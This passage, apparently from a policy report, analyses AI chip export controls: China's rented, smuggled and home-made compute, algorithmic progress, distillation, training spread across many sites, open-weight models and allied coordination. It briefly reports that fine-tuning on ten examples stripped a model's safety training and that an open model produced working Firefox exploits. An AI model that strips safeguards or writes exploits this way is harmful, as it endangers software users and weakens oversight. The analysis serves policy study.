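The US government had some reasons not to restrict Chinese developers' rental of computing power. The rentals earned money for American companies and may have let US intelligence agencies see what the developers were doing. Tan argues that the government can use this restriction only once, and some officials may also have wanted to save it for a time when Chinese AI seemed more threatening.

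Chinese companies used the opportunity openly. The start-up INF Tech rented about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, which are also Blackwells. At about 2.5 H100s per B200, that is equivalent to about 37,500 H100s. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres, where many Chinese customers have contracts for five to seven years.

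ChinaTalk puts China's rented compute at about 1 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It added up known projects, assigned a range to each and allowed for unreported contracts. The biggest uncertainty is a large ByteDance cluster in Johor, Malaysia. King considers 670,000 the most likely figure if press reports are accurate. She also calculated an upper limit by starting with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, then subtracting sales to China, sales to companies that don't rent out chips, and the capacity that the leading American developers use. That left about 9 million available to rent. It is implausible that Chinese companies rent all of it, but cloud companies do not publish figures that would rule out several million.

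Distance probably does little to limit the use of rented chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts the chips are much use because of the delay in communicating with a distant data centre. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, so a few extra milliseconds between Johor and Beijing matter little. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in Southeast Asia, which also suggests that distance is manageable. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

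The US export control bureau says its November 2026 rule on data centres is meant to align controls on remote access with those on physical shipments (BIS 2026). INF Tech's chips are equivalent to about 5,700 H100s, more than seven times the rule's threshold. The deadline for existing data centres is mid-February 2027, so it is too early to know how far rental will fall.

Enforcement will depend largely on cloud companies knowing who their customers are, but shell companies can hide a customer's owner. Chinese companies could also move their rentals to the United States, where the bureau has less authority because supplying a domestic data centre is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by treating remote access as an export. Tan reported in May 2026 that the House of Representatives had passed it.

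### China's own chips

China's main AI chip designer, Huawei, will produce about 1.5 million processors in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The 2026 processors will have as much computing power as 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia will produce 5.9 million processors, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips but supply less than 4 per cent as much computing power. That figure rises only to 6 per cent if we take the high end of Epoch AI's range for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia.

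Huawei accounts for about four-fifths of the AI computing power that Chinese companies produce. The rest comes from firms such as Alibaba, Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu. If Huawei's share holds, China's total output in 2026 will be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

**Fabrication.** Without EUV machines, China's leading foundry, SMIC, has to make advanced chips using repeated exposures on older equipment. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia's new Rubin chips use. A chip with more transistors in the same area can generally do more calculations per second. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at about half TSMC's density through 2030, because TSMC is improving too.

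**Yield.** Yield falls steeply as dies, the pieces of silicon that make up a processor, get larger. If defects fall at random with density D, the share of working dies of area A is

Y = e^(−D × A)

In an example from Epoch AI, 70 per cent of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect density, 35 per cent of 400-square-millimetre dies would work, but only 18 per cent at 665 and 12 per cent at 800. This probably explains why Huawei built its newest processor, the Ascend 950, from two dies of about 400 square millimetres, when the previous model used two of about 665. The smaller dies roughly double the yield but leave less silicon for computing. The Ascend 950 is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

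SMIC's capacity doesn't seem to be the tightest limit now. A standard wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres, and about 50 of them would work at a yield of 35 per cent. Huawei's 1.5 million processors need 3 million dies, or about 5,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Phones and other products need some of that capacity, but even a much lower yield would leave room for more AI processors.

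**High-bandwidth memory** is the tightest limit. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. The table shows how much Huawei's output still depends on foreign memory. The last column multiplies Epoch AI's chip counts by each chip's speed relative to an H100.

| Huawei's output in 2026 | Chips | Where the memory comes from | H100-equivalents |
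|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese firms can make | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 40,000 |

About two-fifths of Huawei's computing power relies on foreign memory. Some of the processor dies are foreign too. In 2024 Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through another company, and a teardown of the Ascend 910C found both TSMC dies and Korean memory. Figures for China's "domestic production" therefore overstate what it could make without any imports.

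In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. Epoch AI expects no usable Chinese machine until after 2030. If a team went from a 2025 prototype to mass production in half the thirteen years ASML needed, it would finish in 2031 or 2032.

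### When might the limits ease?

| Limit | Forecast |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | The Chinese maker CXMT devotes 30,000 wafers a month to it by the end of 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028 |
| Transistor density | SMIC reaches nothing finer than the 5-nanometre class before 2030 |
| Speed of each chip | Huawei stays three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030 |
| EUV machines | China has none in production before 2030 |

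More memory won't immediately add much computing power. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei relied only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028. That is barely more than it will make in 2026 with the help of stocks of foreign memory, and only about 1 per cent of Nvidia's expected output in 2028. Chips with slower memory could raise the total, but Huawei's published plans for the following years don't include them. Smuggling in ten times the domestic supply of memory would cost over $40 billion and still leave Huawei at about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

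Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory. That would be a small share of world output if Nvidia kept growing, but it is between half and four-fifths of what Nvidia will make in 2026. A coalition trying to keep a large lead might consider this a success, but one trying to prevent anyone outside its rules from having as much compute as a leading American company has today would have only a few years left.

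Huawei also plans to get around its lack of EUV machines by stacking two layers of processor silicon, starting with phone chips in 2026 and reaching AI chips in 2030. Export controls do not cover most of the bonding tools it needs for two layers. Yield is again the difficulty, because both layers have to work. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, about half the stacks made from two phone dies would work, but only about 1 per cent of those made from two 800-square-millimetre dies. Nvidia plans to stack much denser silicon in 2028.

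### Adding up the four sources

China can use bought, smuggled or domestically made chips for several years, but rented chips only for the length of a contract. To compare these sources over one year, the table includes only capacity newly rented in the latest year. This is about 60 per cent of ChinaTalk's estimate, assuming that Chinese rentals have grown as fast as world chip sales.

| Source | H100-equivalents a year | Range | Basis |
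|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed purchases | 100,000 | Not available | Nvidia's sales in the third quarter of 2026; shipments have stopped |
| Smuggled chips | 480,000 | 189,000–1.3 million | Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 |
| Rented chips | 600,000 | 360,000–1.1 million | 60% of ChinaTalk's estimate of rented compute |
| Domestic production | 1.1 million | Up to about 1.7 million | Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei in 2026, plus a fifth of the total for other firms |
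| Total | 2.3 million | Up to about 4.2 million | |

The total is rough because it combines figures from 2025 and 2026, and nobody has published an estimate of smuggling for 2026. The United States reportedly received 78 per cent of all new compute in early 2026. If it gets the same share of Nvidia's output of 23 million H100-equivalents, it gains about 18 million, and Google's processors would add several million more. China therefore gains at most about an eighth as much new compute as the United States, and less than a quarter even with every source at the top of its range.

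Domestic production supplies slightly less than half of China's new compute. With that alone, China would get about one H100-equivalent for every 21 that Nvidia makes. IFP, a Washington think tank, similarly estimates a 21- to 49-fold American advantage in chips made in 2026 if there were no exports to China and no smuggling. The other three sources supply the rest of China's new compute. American policy can reduce all three, although smuggling has proved the hardest to stop.

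Estimates of China's total stock of computing power lead to a similar conclusion. ChinaTalk put it at 2.8 million H100-equivalents in spring 2026, including rented chips, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A companion ChinaTalk article reached almost the same number by estimating how much compute China's AI companies need, though it acknowledges that this involved even more guesswork. Epoch AI estimates that Google has almost 4 million H100-equivalents in processors of its own design, in addition to the Nvidia chips it owns. Still, 2.3 million H100-equivalents a year would fill 23 clusters of 100,000 chips if one organisation could gather them all. In practice, many companies share them and use a large part to serve customers.

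### Do controls hasten self-sufficiency?

Critics of export controls argue that they create the competitor they are meant to prevent. CNAS warns that relying too heavily on them alienates allies and encourages rival supply chains. The effect on software may matter as much as the effect on factories. Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's processors, Huawei sent engineers. Even with their help, DeepSeek could not complete a training run, and it returned to Nvidia. If controls leave developers no choice, they will have to find and report the faults in Huawei's software, which is how Nvidia's software improved. Nvidia argues that selling widely keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology.

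The main reply is that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. It set up a national chip fund in 2014, and its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, set goals for making more chips at home. CXMT was founded in 2016. Huawei released the first version of its AI software in 2018, a year before the United States put the company on the Entity List. China has also turned down American chips it could have bought. After Washington lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. IFP expects Beijing to keep steering customers to Chinese chips through purchasing rules, whatever the United States does.

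These facts show that China's programme would continue if the controls ended, but the controls may still have affected its pace. A government that has wanted self-sufficiency for years may spend much more on it once a foreign supplier has cut it off. China's refusal of the H20 is also weak evidence of what it would have done without controls, because by then it had good reason to regard American supplies as unreliable.

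The critics' argument that banning Nvidia sales helps Chinese chipmakers is fairly weak for the next year or two and stronger after that. Components, rather than demand, currently limit Chinese production. Huawei can sell about as many AI chips as its memory supply allows, so a ban on Nvidia sales does little to increase its output. IFP therefore argues that American sales would add to China's total compute without replacing Chinese chips. Controls on memory and chipmaking machines, by contrast, limit Chinese supply directly. But if Chinese memory becomes plentiful around 2028 or later, Huawei will need customers for many more chips, and a ban on Nvidia sales would give it a protected market. That market is large, as China's purchases of Nvidia's H20 alone came to almost $18 billion before the restrictions of April 2025.

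Controls on rental involve a similar trade-off. Tan argues that blocking rental would increase American bargaining power in the short term, because China would have fewer alternatives to licensed chips. But it could also lead Beijing to speed up its own chip production, and could push data centres in other countries towards Chinese suppliers.

For now, other excluded states can't rely on China to replace American chips, because Chinese companies have very few to spare for export. Huawei could begin to supply these states if its output grew as much by 2030 as the optimistic scenario allows. China's factories would then be part of what every excluded state could fall back on if it rejected the rules.

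## Does controlling chips still control what AI can do?

China gains at most about an eighth as much new computing power each year as the United States. The usefulness of that gap depends on the coalition's aim. It may want to keep excluded states behind the frontier, or to keep their AI below a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Better algorithms can let excluded states reach that level even if they remain behind the frontier.

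Researchers define a country's effective compute as its computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. If a new method doubles efficiency and everyone can use it, a country with eight times its rival's computing power still has eight times the rival's effective compute. But the rival's effective compute has also doubled, which brings it closer to any fixed level it hasn't yet reached.

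The same arithmetic converts a gap in chips into a delay. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 5-fold a year. If efficiency also rises 3-fold a year, effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year. A follower whose training runs are an eighth the size of the leader's, and grow as fast, then reaches each level of effective compute about nine months after the leader (ln 8 / ln 15 = 0.77 years). With a 21-fold gap, roughly what China would face if it had only its own chips, the delay would be a little over 13 months. A follower that started with the 8-fold gap and got no new chips would fall ever further behind the frontier, but better methods alone would bring it to today's leading level in under two years (ln 8 / ln 3 = 1.9).

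### How fast do the methods improve?

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. The two ends of Barnett's range, 3-fold and 60-fold, come from quite different methods.

The low figure comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold reduction each year. The estimate covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out later stages such as training a model to reason step by step.

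The high figure comes from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025). Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their average score on ten tests. Within each group, he picked out the models that had needed less training compute than any before them and drew a line through them. The slopes showed the compute needed for a given score falling by about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, with a weighted average of 57-fold and a median of 16-fold.

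A critic pointed out that a spread that wide is a bad sign. At one capability level, the trend line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less about a week later, too soon for algorithms to have become ten times better. When Scher left out Grok 3 and another suspect model, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. His own overall estimate is 20-fold, so the 60-fold figure is best read as a high estimate that he doesn't expect to hold. Even the critic forecast a fall of about 13-fold on Scher's measure over the following year, but warned that the tests would overstate real progress.

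Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects these and other estimates, including two statistical ones, one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker and one by Ho and colleagues.

| Estimate | Method | Yearly fall in training compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical model, pre-training only | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Statistical model | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
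| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Statistical model of combined test scores | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Direct comparison of models with similar scores | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Scher, 2025 | Lines through the most efficient models | 16-fold or 57-fold | 2 to 200, around his own estimate of 20 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement based on all of these | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

All of these estimates rely on limited data, because the leading companies no longer publish how much compute they use. One of Ho's models also assumes that every laboratory is equally skilled at any given date. Whitfill argued that correcting this assumption could reduce the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

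The cost of running models has fallen at a similar pace. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could answer 75 per cent of a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents each. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents each. The cost falls fastest when an ability is new, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

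The fall in prices overstates what an excluded state gains, because part of it comes from newer chips, which the state can't buy, and from competition between sellers. Scher cites work by Gundlach and colleagues that removed both effects and found that better algorithms cut prices by a factor of about three each year.

### From 100,000 chips to 100

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 100,000 chips to train today. If methods improve by a factor of g each year, then after t years 100,000 / gᵗ of the same chips could train it in the same time. The last column shows when the number of chips needed drops below 760 H100s, the size at which the American rule of November 2026 begins to cover data centres that serve Chinese companies.

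| Yearly progress | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Below 760 chips after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 33,000 | 11,000 | 3,700 | 4.4 years |
| 10-fold | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 2.1 years |
| 60-fold | 1,700 | 28 | Less than 1 | 1.2 years |

"Less than one" means that a single chip would finish the job in about half the time. Progress of 60-fold a year for three years is hard to believe, particularly if progress slows as a capability ages, the way price declines do. But a slowdown wouldn't make the ceiling effective. If progress were 60-fold in the first year, 10-fold in the second and 5-fold in the third, the job would still need only 33 chips.

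H100s have sold for about $25,000 each in smuggling cases. At that price, 100,000 chips cost $2.5 billion, 3,700 cost about $90 million and 100 cost $2.5 million. China can already gather 100,000 chips, so the table matters less for it than for poorer states, companies and eventually criminal groups.

A coalition could respond by lowering its thresholds every year, but it would then have to monitor smaller and smaller buyers. Barnett thinks that governments would probably also have to restrict research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. They might keep track of researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Few people can advance the frontier, so a secret programme would struggle to recruit them unnoticed. Tracking researchers would help much less once AI systems could do the research.

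### Who gains most from a better method?

New methods may not help everyone equally, although the arithmetic so far assumes they do. Earlier work had credited algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the main inventions on small models and found that they explained less than a 10-fold gain. They estimated that everything else in the literature added less than another 10-fold. Much of the remaining gain appears only at large scale. Switching from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer cut the computing needed about 6-fold in a tiny training run and 26-fold in one 30 times larger.

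A state with little computing power would then gain less from the same published paper than a state with more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case, in which capabilities eventually stagnate if compute stops growing, however good the algorithms become. The experimental evidence is fairly weak, though. Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations and that the conclusions about modern models extrapolate from them by a factor of 100,000.

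*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that training compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period it studied, while methods that all developers share improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. Leading developers therefore stayed ahead mainly by using more chips. But the compute needed to reach modest levels of ability fell by as much as 8,000-fold.

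The best algorithms favour large computers, but small developers still gain a lot, probably because much "algorithmic" progress comes from better training data. Epoch AI thinks data may account for most of this progress, and a stronger model is one of the best sources of good data.

### Learning from another model's answers

In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains a weaker one, the student, to reproduce its answers. If the developer also has the teacher's weights, the student can learn from the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next word, which contains much more information than the answer alone. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability and took 3 per cent as much compute to train. That figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher, but another developer has usually done that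 training already.

Chip controls do little to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. A developer in an excluded state needs an account to use a closed model as a teacher. The model's owner can close accounts, and Anthropic reportedly cut off OpenAI's staff, but a determined customer can buy access through intermediaries. A developer needs no one's permission to use an open-weight model as the teacher.

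Distillation helps followers catch up much more than it helps them overtake, because the student model needs a teacher model that already has the ability. It therefore does little harm to a coalition that only wants to stay ahead. It is a bigger problem for a coalition that wants to limit how capable AI becomes, because each advance by the coalition's own laboratories gives outsiders a better model to copy, so the limit would have to apply to members too.

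Copying may also partly explain how developers with few chips stay close to the leaders. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as its Chinese competitors MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Good engineering matters too, and nobody outside these companies knows how much of their progress comes from copying.

### Training across many small sites

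A large training run normally needs its chips in one place. After every step, which takes seconds, the chips have to combine their updates to the model, and only very fast connections can carry that much data. Newer methods reduce the traffic by letting each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites average their changes.

A full copy of a model with 72 billion parameters, stored in two bytes each, is 144 gigabytes and takes 19 minutes to send at one gigabit per second. If each training step takes ten seconds, sending a copy after every step would make training far too slow. Sending one every 500 steps, or about every 83 minutes, would lengthen the run by less than a quarter, and compression would shorten the delay. Barnett cites a model of this size, Covenant-72B, whose developers trained it over the internet with participants who did not have to trust one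 another.

Spreading the work across many sites makes it harder to detect, since regulators look for big data centres, but it does not reduce the total number of chips required. A coalition that rations chips tightly would therefore lose little control, while one that lets chips circulate and watches only the largest sites would lose a lot. Algorithmic progress makes the problem worse. If the number of chips needed falls 10-fold a year, the capability in the example needs 1,000 chips after two years, which ten sites with 100 chips each could supply.

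Barnett mentions limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters as one countermeasure. This works because each site normally has to hold a whole copy of the model. Internet providers could also look for suspicious transfers, though a skilled operator might disguise them.

### Running a model, and releasing one

A trained model needs only a few chips to run. A single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has enough memory for the leading open models. The best open models that fit on one consumer graphics card trail the most advanced models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

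If the developer publishes a model's weights, the coalition has for practical purposes lost control of that capability. Anyone can copy the file, and no inspector can confirm that every copy is gone. Users can run the model without a provider, so no company can refuse a request or close an account. Safety training offers little protection, because users can train the model further. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which training on ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, compromised a model's safety training. The same attack worked on a closed model through its maker's customisation service, but the maker could withdraw that service. A coalition can still refuse new chips to a state that misuses an open model, but the state can keep running the model on the chips it already has.

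Such models can already do serious damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

Published models also leave every excluded state better off if it refuses the coalition's rules, because it can still use the best model that anyone has released. Chinese companies are the main suppliers. In July 2026 their open-weight models held the top five places by use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Luong argues in *Two Loops* (2026) that this openness also helps Chinese developers, because wide use leads to improvements that keep them near the frontier despite their shortage of chips.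 American companies publish weights too, so the coalition would have to restrain its own members' firms as well as China's.

Withholding open models would have a drawback. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that they are one of the few ways for countries without large data centres to build their own AI capacity, and that withholding them without offering a supervised alternative would push users towards smuggled hardware and unmonitored providers. This argument is strongest for models of modest ability and much weaker for a model that could help cause a catastrophe, because supervision can't be added after release.

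### How far behind were the followers in late 2026?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. When the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind. It still led the open models on 3 December, but its lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. There is no clear trend over time. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025.

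Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. That average is close to the nine months that an eightfold gap in compute would predict, though the agreement may be partly luck.

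Public tests probably make trailing models look closer to the leaders than they are, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released, so the actual lag is longer than any of these figures.

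Even a ten-month lag gives a government little time to prepare. If a new model in California turns out to have a dangerous ability, officials may have less than a year to patch software, screen orders for synthetic DNA or take other precautions before anyone can download a model with the same ability. Chip controls may lengthen the lag, but the record gives little reason to expect them to make it permanent.

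### What more chips still buy

The best reply is that a state with a capable model still needs many chips to run many copies of it. If one copy occupies eight chips, a state with 1,000 chips can run 125 copies and a state with a million can run 125,000, so the second state can use AI throughout its industry, armed forces and laboratories. Chip controls therefore work better against harms that require many copies, such as a large cyber campaign or a military build-up. Someone trying to design a pathogen may need only a few copies and some time.

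The newest models also do better when they spend longer reasoning, so their abilities depend on the computing power used to run them as well as to train them. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained with about a tenth of the compute of a model the company had released seven and a half months earlier, and outperformed it. But Scher notes that it was more expensive to use because it wrote much longer answers. This offset some of the saving in training. If dangerous abilities require very long reasoning on many chips, they will stay inside large data centres, where governments have a better chance of noticing them.

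Research also requires chips. Many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, so laboratories have to test them at scale, and a laboratory with little compute can test fewer. Spending by the leading companies is consistent with this. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that spending serves customers, but Anthropic knows the latest algorithms as well as any company and has not found that they let it use fewer chips.

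Automated research could make the advantage much larger. If AI systems do the work of researchers, a country with twenty times as many chips can run roughly twenty times as many of these systems. Economists describe the returns to research with a number, r, where each doubling of total research effort multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ. If r is above 1, each round of improvement makes the next one come faster, while if r is below 1, progress slows. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1, and Epoch AI argues that they may be too high because they don't account for how many past gains came from larger training runs.

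Its article says an explosion of this kind probably won't happen, but puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year at about 15 per cent. The countries with the most chips would probably achieve this first. If their methods then leaked, others would need only one chip at the end of the year to match a capability that required 100,000 at the start.

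## Would the controlling countries act together, and how could others hit back?

Better algorithms weaken a chip embargo over several years, but a supplier that keeps selling can undo it much faster. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany would all have to refuse the same buyers. Firms in several of these countries earn a large part of their income in China, the buyer they would most often have to refuse.

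### Why each supplier is tempted to sell

When a country blocks a sale, its firms lose the revenue, but every member of the coalition shares the gain in security. That gain is lost if another supplier takes the order.

Suppose, with invented figures, that six countries can each sell a rival the same chipmaking machine. The sale earns the seller 10. Keeping the machine from the rival is worth 12 to each of the six, or 72 to the group. A supplier that is sure nobody else will sell gives up 10 to gain 12, so it refuses. But if there is a 25 per cent chance that someone else takes the order, refusing is worth only 0.75 × 12 = 9, and the supplier sells. The group then gives up an expected 54 in security for a sale worth 10. In general, a supplier refuses if

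(1 − p) × b ≥ π

where p is the chance that another supplier steps in, b is the supplier's own share of the security gain, and π is its profit on the sale.

The value of p is practically zero for EUV machines, because only ASML makes them. It is much higher for tools that etch or deposit layers, because American, Japanese and Chinese firms all make them. The value of b also differs between countries. A government that thinks Chinese AI threatens the United States more than its own country will put a low value on refusing.

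American toolmakers already complain about this problem. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials are not allowed to service equipment in Chinese plants known to make advanced chips, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still can. The American firms lose the business, and the Chinese plants keep running.

### What four suppliers have done

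The sales shares in this table come from company accounts and, for South Korea, trade statistics.

| Supplier | Business in China | Main restrictions | Where it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 41% of ASML's machine sales, 2024 | No EUV machines; licences for the best machines of the previous generation from September 2023, and for more models a year later | Servicing of machines already in China |
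| Japan | About 40% of Tokyo Electron's revenue, year to March 2025 | Licences for 23 kinds of equipment from July 2023 | Servicing |
| South Korea | About a third of chip exports, 2024 | No ban of its own on high-bandwidth memory; its firms come under the US rule of December 2024 | Telling its firms not to replace an American supplier |
| Taiwan | 11% of TSMC's revenue, 2024 | TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020; Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own control list in June 2025 | Moving half of the production for American customers to the United States |

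The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. This was the easiest restriction to accept, because ASML had no Chinese EUV business to lose and no competitor that might take it. Restricting the previous generation of machines was harder, because ASML was already selling many of them to China. After the United States introduced controls in October 2022, the Dutch trade minister said her country would not simply copy them. The Netherlands agreed to its own restrictions early in 2023, but they took effect only in September, and Chinese chipmakers used the time to stock up. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023 and 41 per cent in 2024, partly because ASML could finally fill old orders when other customers postponed theirs.

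Japan's export controls on chip tools require a licence for every destination. They don't name China, but licences are easier to get for 42 friendly countries and territories, and China isn't one of them. In 2024 Chinese officials reportedly threatened severe economic retaliation if Japan also restricted servicing of the tools. Toyota told the Japanese government that it feared losing minerals it needs to make cars. A government that restricts chip tools may therefore face opposition from industries outside chipmaking.

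South Korea is the clearest case of a supplier that could gain from another's exclusion. In 2023, while Beijing was investigating the American memory maker Micron, Washington reportedly asked Seoul to keep Samsung and SK Hynix from taking over Micron's Chinese sales. China then barred Micron from important infrastructure, and a South Korean official said the companies would decide for themselves. Both companies also make much of their ordinary memory in Chinese factories that run on American equipment. Washington gave those factories open-ended permission to import equipment in 2023, withdrew it in 2025 and replaced it with yearly approvals. The United States therefore has leverage over both companies, but so does China, because the factories are on its soil.

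Taiwan has accepted the largest single loss. Huawei provided about 14 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2019, but TSMC stopped supplying it the next year, when a US foreign direct product rule left TSMC little choice. TSMC soon sold the capacity to other customers. Taiwan also depends on the United States for its defence, which gives it a reason to cooperate unrelated to AI. It has resisted Washington mainly over where chips should be made. In 2025 the US commerce secretary proposed that half of the chips Americans need should be made in the United States, and Taiwan's chief negotiator said Taiwan would not agree.

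In September 2025, Taiwan also tried to use chips in a dispute of its own. It announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's office there, but suspended the limits within days. A coalition would have to stop its members from doing this, because buyers that follow the safety rules must be able to count on getting their chips.

### How Washington puts pressure on its allies

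The United States could restrict most foreign suppliers directly through the foreign direct product rule, but it has usually preferred to let allies write their own controls. Its December 2024 equipment rule exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands, which had comparable restrictions, but not those from South Korea or Taiwan.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), a bill introduced that April, would set the allies a deadline. Officials would have 60 days to list the equipment that China cannot yet make in quantity at comparable quality. The list would have to include all immersion lithography machines, the generation before EUV. Allied suppliers would have 150 days in total to stop selling this equipment to China and other listed countries, and to stop servicing advanced plants there. If an ally failed to act, the United States would impose the restrictions on that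 country's exports itself. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for allies that were taking verifiable steps. An ally that later adopted matching controls could get the American ones lifted.

A US bill would cut off foreign equipment, servicing and technical support to every plant run by five Chinese chipmakers, including Huawei, SMIC and CXMT, according to the office of its Senate sponsor, Senator Ricketts (2026). The bill aims to put allied toolmakers under the same curbs as their American competitors, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Propose Crackdown on Chip Tool Sales to China* (2026).

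In the invented example, such a law adds a penalty for selling. The supplier was only 1 short of refusing, so a penalty of 1 would be enough. The law also lowers p because it restricts every supplier at once. The Netherlands gains more by refusing to sell an immersion machine if it knows that Japan's Nikon, which also makes them, can't take the order.

The Dutch government nevertheless rejected the US MATCH Act in November 2026. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns about sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML. The government called the bill's reach over ASML's sales in China unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that as much as $9 billion in sales could be at risk.

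The bill passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 22 April but had not reached a vote of the full House or Senate by 22 July (TrendForce, 2026). In December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the bill might be delayed until the following year. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, supporters would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

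Washington can probably get its allies to match most of its restrictions, although with delays that let China stock up. But it has pressed them only on what China may buy, so the Netherlands and Japan haven't had to agree on any rule about how developers should test or train AI.

### Pax Silica

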